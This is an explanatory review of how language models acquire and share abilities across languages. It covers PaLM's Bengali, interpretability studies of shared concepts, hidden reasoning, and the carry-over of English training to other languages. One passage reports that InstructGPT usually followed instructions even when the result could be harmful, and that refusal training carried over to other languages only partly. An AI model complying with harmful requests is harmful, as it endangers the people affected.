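In April 2023, a large television audience heard the idea that a model could pick up a language by itself. In a post of 16 April, reproduced by Futurism, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* described an AI program that spoke a language "it was never trained to know". The transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), says the program was Google's and the language was that of Bangladesh. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told *60 Minutes* that after very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali".

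BuzzFeed News reported that the program was PaLM and covered the reply from Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face who had previously co-led Google's AI ethics team. She pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's training data, according to Google's own paper on the model. A Google spokesperson answered that the company had never denied this. He said it had trained PaLM to complete sentences in Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions.

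*Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* gives Bengali's share of PaLM's training data as 0.006%, less than a quarter of Mitchell's figure of 0.026%. Out of 780 billion tokens, that is about 47 million rather than 203 million. The higher figure is almost certainly right. Briakou and colleagues counted about 827,000 instances in Bengali, 508,000 in Telugu and 1.17 million in Thai. Telugu made up 0.02% of the data and Thai 0.04%, so Bengali's share should fall between them. For 0.006% to be correct, the average Bengali instance would have to be less than a fifth as long as the average Telugu one. The most likely explanation is an error that turned 0.026 into 0.006. If the higher figure is right, PaLM's training data contained about 127 times as much French as Bengali, rather than 550 times.

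Either way, PaLM was trained on plenty of Bengali. If a Bengali word takes four tokens, 203 million tokens is about 50 million words, or 500 novels of 100,000 words each. The CBS claim was therefore wrong. Google's defence, that it never set out to teach PaLM to translate Bengali, is consistent with the evidence. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a stronger claim at the company's 2022 developer conference, where he said that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

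In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) doubted this because developers rarely know in detail what their training data contain. Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, had by then found 43,046 Bengali–English pairs in PaLM's data. They checked the quality of the pairs mainly in French, and expected their tools to be less reliable in languages with little text. But even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were false, more than 4,000 would remain.

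Manyika's claim was partly right, because a little prompting did make a large difference. When Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate English into Bengali with a standard prompt and no examples, it wrote Bengali for only 66.5% of the sentences. With five examples, it wrote Bengali every time, and its chrF score, which measures overlap with a human translation in short runs of characters, rose from 27.8 to 47.2. But a score of 47.2 hardly supports "all of Bengali". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what the phrase meant and how Google had tested it.

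Mitchell's reply refutes the idea that PaLM produced Bengali from nothing. It doesn't explain how PaLM could solve school mathematics problems in Bengali, unless the Bengali text also contained enough worked mathematics to learn from. There were also few translated pairs; the smallest set Briakou and colleagues used to train a French translation system had about 550,000, nearly 13 times as many. PaLM probably learned some of its Bengali abilities from text in other languages.

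### Does more text mean more skill?

If foreign text in the training data explains a model's skill in foreign languages, the model should do better in languages it has seen more of. This was true of RoBERTa, but *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* found no strong correlation between a language's share of PaLM's training data and PaLM's math score in that language.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Blevins and Zettlemoyer compared how languages ranked by amount of text and by score, whereas the PaLM study emphasised the small gap between the average scores for rare and common languages. If the ten non-English languages in the PaLM study are ranked by share of the training data (0.026% for Bengali) and by score when PaLM reasons in the language of the question, the correlation is 0.64. That is within RoBERTa's range, although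 with ten languages chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in twenty. PaLM may therefore have done better in languages with more text, but a shortage of text lowered its scores much less than RoBERTa's, which were far worse in Greek than in French. PaLM did about as well in Bengali as in French.

The PaLM study suggests that model size explains the difference, since earlier work linking skill to data volume used smaller models. Briakou and colleagues' translation results allow a closer comparison of model sizes, because their small models trained on roughly the same mix of languages as PaLM and translated the same sentences. The scores below are average BLEU for translation into English with five examples in the prompt. The 44 languages are grouped by how much text PaLM's data contained in each.

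| Model | Most text (4 languages) | Medium (11) | Least text (29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 14.8 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| 8 billion parameters | 30.4 | 21.4 | 6.6 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 40.6 | 40.0 | 35.4 |

The smallest model's score in the languages with the least training text was about 5% of its score in the four languages with the most. The figure was 22% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for PaLM. Model size may not explain all of this improvement, because PaLM also trained on about seven times as much text as the small models, including more Bengali and Lao in absolute terms.

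The type of task probably matters too. Predicting a missing Greek word requires Greek vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and a model learns very little of these from English text. A school arithmetic problem in Bengali requires less knowledge of the language, because the model only has to understand a few everyday sentences and could have learned the arithmetic in English. If so, more Bengali text should help a great deal until the model can follow the question, and much less after that. PaLM's poor results in Quechua and GPT-3's near-total failure in Telugu would then be cases where the model hadn't reached that point.

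This explanation fits the results better than size or task alone, but it was proposed after the results were known. Neither study varied only the amount of Bengali, so neither can show where the benefit of more Bengali text levels off.

### Experiments that change the training text

More recent experiments have changed the training text directly. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). For each pair of languages, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text without its bilingual documents, which made up about 2% of it. They also trained two more models, adding back only the translations for one and only the documents that mixed languages without translating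 for the other.

Removing the bilingual documents cut the average BLEU score for translation from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the translations, about 14% of the removed documents, raised it to 20.2, while restoring the mixed-language documents, which were five times as common, raised it only to 12.4. The most useful text came from sources such as doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and Airbnb listings.

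The collapse was partly a failure to switch languages. When asked to translate English into German, the model trained without bilingual documents wrote German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the ordinary model. When the model without bilingual documents did write German, it usually kept the gist but lost detail. For example, it translated "kids" as *Familie* and left out "immediately".

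Other abilities barely changed. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the French score was 38.0% with bilingual documents and 38.5% without them. The average fell from 30.4% to 27.5% on one test of answering questions across languages, and rose from 21.7% to 23.2% on another. Shao and colleagues conclude that models can learn to understand and reason across languages without bilingual documents.

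That conclusion is plausible but only partly tested. Some of the reasoning scores were close to guessing, such as the 26% to 29% on the French version of a science exam whose questions mostly have four options, so they had little room to fall. Also, half the training text was in the second language, so the models could have learned to reason in French from French text. Translations might matter more for an English-dominant model with a few million tokens of Bengali. The experiment does separate the effect of translations from the effect of having more text in a language, which the PaLM audit could not do because the languages with more text in PaLM's data also had more translations (a correlation of 0.94).

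Other work suggests that the pairing of sentences matters, as well as the amount of text. In one experiment in *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026), a model trained on translated pairs that had been split into separate sentences translated worse than a model that learned from the pairs through a task linking the two languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a model trained on nine languages. Its researchers deliberately added no translations, but the data still contained small amounts of them.

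Translations may matter more for reasoning in later training than in pretraining. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already pretrained and instruction-tuned, on mathematics problems. Training on the same problems in two languages improved transfer more than training on unmatched problems in several languages. The gain was similar whether the second language was Russian, Bengali, German or Chinese. Shao and colleagues found almost no such benefit in pretraining, but their models were much smaller and weak at reasoning, so those models may have had little reasoning skill to transfer.

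## Shared representations and the role of English inside the model

If PaLM solved Bengali problems with arithmetic it had learned in English, something inside the model must connect the two languages. Otherwise, it would have to learn addition again from Bengali text. Researchers who study the insides of models have found that the first layers convert words from different languages into similar hidden states, the middle layers do most of the computation on these states, and the last layers convert the result into words of the required language. On this account, a model needs Bengali text mainly to learn the two conversions, which would explain how a little text in another language can let a model apply skills it learned in English.

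Several research groups have arrived at versions of this outline, but they disagree about whether the middle layers work in English or in no particular language.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic on its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, traces in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the same short prompt in English, French and Chinese. Each version asks for the opposite of "small" and ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next word should be the answer.

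The researchers described the model's hidden states in terms of features, which are patterns that each tend to activate on one recognisable kind of content, such as small size or the opening quotation mark of a French text. A second program learns to break hidden states into features, and researchers name each feature based on the passages that activate it. They then estimate how strongly each feature raises or lowers later features and the probability of the final word. A circuit is a set of features that together produce an answer.

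In French, the tokenizer first splits the word *contraire* into several tokens. The first layers recombine these and activate features for oppositeness that also respond to other languages. *Petit* activates features for small size. Other early features detect that the text is French, partly from the style of the quotation mark and partly from the beginning of the document.

In the middle layers, features for antonyms activate at the end of the prompt. Together with the features for smallness, they activate features for largeness. In the last layers, the largeness features raise the probability of words for "large", and the features that detected French shift the probability towards *grand*. The Chinese prompt activates many of the same features for smallness, antonyms and largeness, but its language features shift the probability towards 大.

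The feature groups that the researchers labelled multilingual contained 27 features, 20 of which were active on all three prompts. Only ten of the 27 appeared in the simplified circuits for all three prompts, so the features that most influenced the answer varied quite a bit between languages.

A feature can be active while a model produces an answer without contributing to the answer. To test whether these features contributed, the researchers replaced some of them and let the model continue.

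| Features removed | Features put in their place | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Small size | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two replacements are the best evidence that languages share these features, because the substitutes came from English prompts and the model still answered in French or Chinese. But the replacement features for synonyms had to be about four times as strong as normal before they changed the answer, and the researchers used six times. At normal strength, these features evidently don't control the answer alone. The method also can't show how features change which earlier tokens the model uses, and the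 step from "small" to "large" depends partly on that.

Other researchers have found a similar separation between meaning and language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* studies models that switch language by mistake mid-reply, and identifies one process that maintains the intended language and another that represents meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes changing the output language through a small set of features in the final layers, whereas Anthropic's researchers changed it in the first few layers. Both methods could work if the early features for a language activate the late ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared the grammar circuits for English and Chinese and found evidence that models use the same circuit for both.

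### Whether larger models share more

Anthropic's researchers also measured how many features languages share in ordinary text. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features activated anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If the English version activated 60 features and the French version 50, with 40 in common, the overlap would be 40 out of 70, or 57%. They compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

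Features at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were much less so. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap between languages than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large when one of the languages was Chinese, which doesn't share an alphabet with English or French. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, states that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model, and concludes that sharing increases with scale.

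Two models are very little evidence for a trend. They may differ in their training data as well as their size, and the programs that extracted their features may not have worked equally well. "More than twice" could also describe a rise from 10% to 21% or one from 40% to 81%. All three languages have plenty of digital text, so the comparison can't show whether larger models share more between English and a language with less text, such as Swahili.

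The overlap is also higher for longer passages, as Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) noticed in *Circuits Updates*. Features unrelated to meaning, such as those that track position in a text, might inflate the score, or the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as a passage continues. To decide between these explanations, they compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more, whereas in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. Both results favour the second explanation, though Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat them as preliminary.

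The claim about size is still plausible. In Briakou and colleagues' translation tests, the languages with the least text also gained the most from larger models. We would expect this if larger models were better at connecting rare languages to what they had learned elsewhere, although PaLM had also trained on more text than its smaller versions.

### Reading predictions off the middle layers

The idea that these models work in English came before any test of it on their hidden states. In a 2023 article for ERR News, an Estonian outlet, Rait Piir described a machine that "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2, whose training data were about 90% English, uses English as an intermediate language in this way.

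A model normally converts only its last hidden state into a prediction. For each token $t$ in its vocabulary it has a list of numbers $u_t$, and it computes the probability of that token from the hidden state $h$ as

$$P(t) \propto e^{u_t \cdot h}$$

so a token becomes more likely as its list lines up better with the hidden state. Each layer adds something to the hidden state but leaves its length unchanged, which means that the same formula can be applied to a hidden state from the middle of the model. Researchers call this the logit lens. It gives the word that the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing.

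Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. They chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and had English equivalents that were also single tokens, and they prepared shorter lists in German, French and Russian. They used three tasks:

- In the translation task, the model saw four words with their translations and had to translate a fifth, such as the French *fleur* into the Chinese 花.
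- In the repetition task, it had to repeat a word in the same language.
- In the cloze task, it had to supply a missing word from a description, such as "ball" for something that people use to play soccer and basketball.

For each layer, they recorded the probability of the correct word and of its English equivalent. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the pattern for translation into Chinese had three phases. Up to about layer 40, the lens spread probability almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, it favoured the English word, here "flower", even though neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became more probable than the English one only in the last ten layers. The two smaller models, the other languages and an initial test on Mistral-7B gave similar results.

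It would be easy to conclude that Llama 2 translates *fleur* into English and then translates "flower" into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues stopped short of this because the lens misses most of what a hidden state contains. They measured how closely each hidden state lined up with the vocabulary in general, using

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_t, u_{t'}) \text{ over all pairs of tokens}}$$

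A typical token would score 100%. The hidden states scored only about 20% until layer 70, and their score then rose to about 30% as the prediction switched from English to Chinese. So through most of the model, the hidden state consists largely of information that has little direct bearing on the next word, which could include the context and the language of the answer.

Wendler and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle layers represent concepts rather than words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because so much of the model's training data was English. The formula for the lens can make a small difference in closeness look decisive. If the score $u_t \cdot h$ is 3 points higher for "flower" than for 花, the lens gives the English word about 20 times the probability, since $e^3 \approx 20$. A hidden state that is slightly closer to English and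 one that contains only an English word could both produce a reading of "flower".

### English, neutral concepts, or both

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, go further than Wendler and colleagues. They applied the logit lens to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and found that words that carry much of the meaning first appeared in a form close to English. They also tried activation steering, which adds a list of numbers to the hidden states to push the output in a chosen direction. Steering worked better when the numbers were computed from English text than from text in the language of the prompt and reply. The steering result is stronger evidence than the lens readings because it comes from changing the model's output. They conclude that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever language the user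 writes in.

The steering result could occur even if the model doesn't think in English. If French and English share concepts, and the model represents them most cleanly when it processes English, then English text would give the best steering results in both languages. A good test would compare English text with text in a mixture of other languages.

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison using a method that Dumas and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers take hidden states from the same model as it translates "mill" between other pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, then average them and insert the result into the Estonian prompt. If the model then writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the inserted average must carry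 the concept in a form the model can use to write French, even though none of the hidden states came from a French or Estonian prompt.

They applied this to EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. For most language pairs, the model translated the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated the word normally. They also inserted hidden states from a prompt that only copied an English word. If the model worked in English, these states should have produced the best translations. They did for translation into English, at least early in training, but for translation into Chinese and Russian they were no better than the average over other languages and sometimes worse.

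Some of the apparent gains came from the model choosing a different meaning for an ambiguous word. The French *avocat* can mean "attorney" or "avocado", and EuroLLM switched from the wrong meaning to the right one after the insertion. Averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity that exists in only a few of them. This result is useful because a hidden state that carried only the French word would have kept both meanings.

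Schut and colleagues' results favour English, while Körner and colleagues found that other languages served just as well. The two results may be compatible. Körner and colleagues averaged over dozens of language pairs, which removes much of what is peculiar to each, whereas Schut and colleagues compared English with only the language of the prompt. English also made up half of EuroLLM's data for most of its training, compared with about 90% of Llama 2's, so we expect EuroLLM's concepts to be less close to English.

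The study of Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread supports the idea that concepts are language-neutral, with English as the default. The features for largeness had stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the French or Chinese words, which depended more on additional features for producing a particular word in a particular language. The English quotation mark also worked differently from the others, mostly by suppressing features that would have held back the English word. The stronger direct connections to English words could also explain what Wendler and colleagues saw in Llama 2. The lens picks up direct connections to words, so it would show "flower" first even if the concept behind it belonged to no language.

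A third possibility is that how much a model relies on English depends on the task and its training data. In the experiments on Llama 2, English appeared less strongly when the model only had to repeat a word. When the word was Chinese, its probability rose alongside that of its English equivalent, or even earlier. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may explain this, since all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. But they used the same Chinese words for translation, where English clearly came first, so the task must also have made a difference. On training data, Shani and Basirat report in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) that Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared English–Japanese models and found that one trained on a balanced mix tended to represent Japanese text in Japanese,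 while an English-dominated one relied more on English.

Models' answers also provide some evidence. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English, or in both. For Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili, Qwen 3-4B answered 66.3% of a set of reading questions correctly in the original language, 86.6% in English and 79.9% with both. On harder exam questions it scored 32.7%, 34.5% and 46.4%. Adding the original text to the English therefore lowered the reading score and raised the exam score, whereas it should have made little difference if the model simply translated everything into English. But Mitra and Agrawal assumed an English pivot without testing for one, and longer prompts can affect scores for reasons unrelated to language.

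### A test of language dominance

Shani and Basirat doubted the logit lens itself. A model learns to convert only its last hidden state into words, so applying the conversion earlier may give misleading results, and earlier researchers had found that it fails for some models, including BLOOM. They instead compared hidden states with each other. They ran 100 matching sentences in each of nine languages through two models and, for every layer, described each language's hidden states as a cloud of points with a centre and a spread. They could then calculate how likely it was that a given hidden state belonged to each cloud. The dominance of a language $T$ over a language $S$ is the average of these probabilities over the $n$ words of the text in $S$:

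$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(T \mid h_j)$$

When Shani and Basirat assigned each word in the middle layers to its most likely cloud, fewer than 5% of the words in any other language ended up in the English one. If the model translated everything into English, hidden states from French or Arabic text should often fall there. Dominance scores were close to 0 in the first and last layers and around 0.1 in the middle for nearly every language. The words that fell most firmly into another language's cloud were mainly punctuation, names, and words that look alike in both languages, such as *club* in French. Shani and Basirat conclude that the models have a shared space in their middle layers and no dominant language.

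Shani and Basirat take a score of 0.1 to mean that each language dominates only about 10% of the words in the others, which may understate the overlap. If the hidden states contained no information about language, each of the nine languages would score one ninth, or 0.11, so the scores in the middle layers are close to what complete sharing would produce. The sharing isn't complete, because somewhat more than half of the words still landed in the cloud of their own language. Hindi also attracted far more words than English did, between 15% and 35% of those in every other language in one of the models. Shani and Basirat suspect that its script and punctuation are responsible, which would mean that the method can pick up things other than meaning.

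The larger problem is that neither model was English-dominant. BLOOM's training data were about 30% English, and the other model, mGPT, was trained on 61 languages, with English and Russian the most prominent. Both have fewer than 2 billion parameters. The test also differs from the logit lens, which compares hidden states with English output words rather than with hidden states from English text. A Chinese sentence's hidden states could lean towards English words under the logit lens and still be separate from those of English text. The study is good evidence that a model can connect languages without a dominant one, but not that Llama 2 does.

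The evidence best supports the view that English-dominant models use shared concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, by an amount that varies with the training data and the task. Replacing features in Haiku showed that meaning and language can change separately, which is hard to explain if the model literally translates into English words. But nearly every measurement on a model trained mostly on English has also found some advantage for English. Most of these experiments used single words or short sentences, where it may make little difference whether the model represents an English word or a concept near one. The difference could matter more for a proverb or a legal term that has no English equivalent.

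### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A model can work out some steps of a problem before it writes them down. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured this hidden reasoning in the eleven languages of MGSM. They used three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on the output of its reasoning model R1. They started each model's written reasoning with a phrase in the language of the question, which kept the rest in that language.

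They first let a model reason in full. Then they cut the reasoning off after none of it, a tenth, two tenths and so on, and made the model answer at once. If it gave the right answer before that answer had appeared in the visible text, it must have worked it out internally or remembered it. To score this, they used

$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

where $a(r)$ is the share of problems that the model solves after seeing a fraction $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of those solutions for which the answer had already appeared. Suppose that a model solves 60% of the problems halfway through, and that the answer had appeared in a quarter of those cases. That point on the curve then counts as 45%. The score is the average over the whole length of the reasoning.

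| Language | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Spanish | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| French | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Russian | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Japanese | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Thai | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Bengali | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
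| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Without writing out any reasoning, models solved around 20% of the problems on the first attempt in several languages, including English, French and Chinese. Larger models scored higher in every language, but scores stayed much lower in Swahili and Telugu. On translated problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the largest model's score in English fell to 0.06, and hidden reasoning almost disappeared in every language.

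Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is substantially weaker in low-resource languages. The score can't fully separate weaker hidden reasoning from weaker mathematics, because it falls whenever a model solves fewer problems. The largest model's accuracy, averaged over all the cut-off points, was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. Dividing each score by the accuracy in that language shows that 71% of the accuracy in English, and 79% in Swahili, came before the answer had appeared. So the model solved far fewer problems in Swahili, but its correct answers there were no more dependent on having already written the answer down. Writing habits also affect the score. Another model from the same Qwen family, trained with reinforcement learning, was more accurate in English but scored only 0.11, because it tended to write the answer early and then keep checking it.

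The models may also have memorized some answers, since MGSM has been public since 2022. Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model had solved without written reasoning and changed one number in each, so that the old answer should have been wrong. The largest model, given ten attempts at each problem and again no written reasoning, produced the old answer at least once for 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones. These figures are upper limits, because the answer hadn't changed in about a tenth of the edited problems. Memorization therefore explains some of the early answers, but probably a minority.

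They then used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the correct answer. The curves had much the same shape in all eleven languages, which suggests that the same layers do the same work regardless of the input language. But the curves can't show which language those layers work in, because the answer is a number and numbers are the same tokens in every language.

Comparing hidden states directly gave more evidence of an English-like path. For each problem, the comparison measured how similar the hidden state in one language was to the hidden state at the same point in the English version. Similarity was higher for languages with plenty of text, including Chinese and Russian, and lower for Japanese, Telugu and Swahili. In German it stayed high even for problems the model got wrong, so it wasn't just a result of reaching the same answer. In Thai it was higher for those the model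 got right. In Swahili it was low either way, and the hidden states were relatively closer to those of other languages.

This fits the idea that a model applies skills from English most easily when it can bring another language close to English. It would also explain why the PaLM study and Saji and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning in English helped Swahili so much. But the similarities are correlations, and related languages may resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with reasoning. A second comparison with Chinese, which Qwen models train on heavily, would have helped show whether the path is peculiar to English or common to all the languages the model knows well.

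### Why languages come to share features

Limited capacity is the simplest explanation for this sharing, but by itself it doesn't explain why Haiku shares more than the smaller model. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and learning "opposite" once takes fewer of them than learning it separately for forty languages. Training rewards better predictions, so it should favour sharing, which frees parameters for other uses. If limited capacity were the main cause, though, small models should share more than large ones. Perhaps a very small model can't learn a feature as abstract as "opposite" and relies on spelling patterns instead.

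Languages also resemble each other because people use them to describe the same world. Words for rain occur near words for clouds and umbrellas in both French and Chinese. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests whether this resemblance is enough to give models similar hidden states by comparing models each trained on a single language. The hidden states of two such models matched better than chance for every pair of languages. An orthogonal rotation, which turns the whole set of hidden states without stretching it, could recover one model's hidden states from the other's. Neither model was trained on the other's language, so the similarity must come from the languages and their subject matter.

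Something still has to align the two languages, and bilingual text could help. The same study suggests that a small set of matching examples is in principle enough to connect separately trained models. A model trained on several languages at once may need even fewer, which would explain why Shao and colleagues found that removing bilingual documents damaged translation but hardly affected other abilities. Names, numerals and program code appear in text of every language and could provide some of the matches.

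Skills can transfer between languages that share no vocabulary. Researchers once thought shared vocabulary might be necessary, since a token such as "hotel" occurs in similar contexts in English, German and Spanish and could draw the rest of each language together. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama tested this idea in 2020 in *On the cross-lingual transferability of monolingual representations*. Wendler and colleagues describe the method as transferring a model to a new language by relearning its embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its starting numbers. A new table can hold an entirely new vocabulary, so the skill must have been in the layers above it. The Haiku example supports this, since the model used the same key features for the English and Chinese prompts, which had no tokens in common. Shared words probably do help, as the French and English words that overlapped in Shani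 and Basirat's test were mostly lookalikes. They may help small models most, since the smaller Anthropic model did worst, relative to Haiku, on languages with different scripts.

### When transfer appears during training

A model could begin with separate representations for each language and merge them later, or it could share them from the start. Körner and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment on 26 versions of EuroLLM saved at different points in training. Inserting a concept from other languages already worked in the early versions, about as well as inserting one from English. They conclude that shared concepts arise early, without a long earlier stage in which each language has its own.

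*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a different order for BLOOM. After 6 billion tokens of training, the model often had a separate feature for each language, such as a detector for the main verb that worked only in English. The features that worked across languages were mostly for punctuation. By 55 billion tokens, many of the separate features had merged, and new features had appeared for concepts such as "boss".

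The two studies may have observed different stages. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if its 26 saved versions were evenly spaced, they were about 150 billion tokens apart. Any changes like those in BLOOM between 6 and 55 billion tokens would then have finished before EuroLLM's second saved version. Also, *Crosscoding Through Time* is mainly about grammar, while Körner and colleagues tested only nouns. Either way, the merging happens in a small early part of training.

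Models take longer to learn to use a shared concept in a particular language. EuroLLM became noticeably better at translating Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian words in the last tenth of its training, when its developers added more high-quality text and replaced translations to and from English with translations between many languages. Körner and colleagues think the new translations were responsible, although the high-quality text was added at the same time and could also have contributed. The model failed to translate most words in Swahili and Welsh throughout training, and neither language was in its training data. It did well in Cantonese, which wasn't in the data either but is close to Mandarin.

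EuroLLM's developers designed it to be multilingual, so its timetable may not apply to a model trained mostly on English. Körner and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on OLMo-2 7B and report that the findings may hold there too. The only non-English text in that model's training data was text its developers hadn't intended to include.

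## How behaviour trained in English carries over

In 2022 OpenAI noticed that a trained behaviour, not just an ability, had carried over from English to other languages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to do what users ask. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own replies to 33,000. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores a reply by how much people are likely to prefer it. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT on 31,000 prompts to favour replies that scored well.

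Nearly all of this was in English. A language-identification program classed about 96% of the 110,000 items as English, but the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or more because such programs make mistakes. That leaves about 1,100 to 4,400 items in all other languages. The researchers estimated that there were at least 20 of these languages. They listed 36, including Esperanto and Tibetan, though some may be the program's errors. Yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages. One published example is a story in French about a frog walking through an ancient city.

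The researchers acknowledged that the evidence was thin. They showed a few examples and didn't measure how often InstructGPT succeeded. It often replied in English to instructions in other languages. The contractors generally skipped languages they couldn't read, but sometimes used a translation service to judge simple cases. GPT-3 could do the same tasks with a carefully worded prompt, so the training probably made an existing ability easier to use rather than creating a new one.

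The result still mattered to OpenAI because people can't supervise a model on every task it performs. If training on some tasks changes behaviour on the rest, the same amount of supervision covers many more tasks. But the behaviour that carried over was following the user's instructions. OpenAI had deliberately not trained InstructGPT to refuse, and the model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. Its French story about a frog is therefore no evidence about whether refusals would carry over.

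### Whether the result needs explaining

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, later wrote on Twitter that "we still don't know why" the model could follow instructions in other languages, and hoped that someone would work it out. A reader on a forum popular with AI safety researchers replied that there was little to work out. The reader argued that if a model can already respond competently in German, training it to follow instructions would naturally generalise to instructions in German. The reader compared this to teaching an AI to drive red cars and finding that it can also drive blue ones.

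The argument depends on the model already understanding the language, which is true of German but not of every language. GPT-3 solved only one of the 250 school problems in Telugu, so the argument doesn't apply there. Another commenter objected that a new language is a new encoding, and that one could surely invent an encoding in which a model can't follow instructions. The commenter withdrew the objection after learning that the model had seen plenty of text in other languages.

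A weaker premise is that "follow instructions" is the only natural lesson to draw from the training. The reader contrasted the training with that of a video-game agent that learns to reach a coin that is always in the same place. That agent could be learning to find the coin or to go to the place, and it goes to the place even when the coin is gone. The reader could think of only one lesson for instructions, but InstructGPT's habit of answering in English suggests that there were at least two. English replies to English instructions fit "answer in the user's language" and "answer in English" equally well, and InstructGPT seems to have learned some of each.

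A third commenter suggested that preference training might mostly change abstract, language-neutral circuits, while language-specific circuits go on translating into and out of them. This wasn't an established fact at the time. In later experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found features for meaning that several languages share. This supports part of the idea, but Anthropic didn't test whether preference training acts on those features.

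Trained behaviours don't all carry over equally well to the other languages a model understands. Earlier studies found that preference training on mostly English data made models worse at answering questions in other languages, and that training models to refuse malicious requests carried over only to a limited extent. If trained behaviour naturally generalised to every language a model understands, all of it should carry over about equally well, so that explanation may be hindsight.

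Other commenters pointed out that Leike hadn't claimed to be surprised. A researcher can expect a result without knowing why it happens, just as hunter-gatherers knew that lightning starts fires without knowing how. One commenter thought the mystery was how the model had learned other languages at all, and that its behaviour in them followed easily from that. The uneven results since then suggest that the behaviour needs its own explanation.

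### Making models less toxic in seventeen languages

The best test of the proposed mechanism concerns toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six pretrained models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the non-toxic continuation more probable relative to the toxic one without needing a reward model. Each model then continued about 1,000 prompts, written to provoke toxic text, in each of 17 languages. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

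| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
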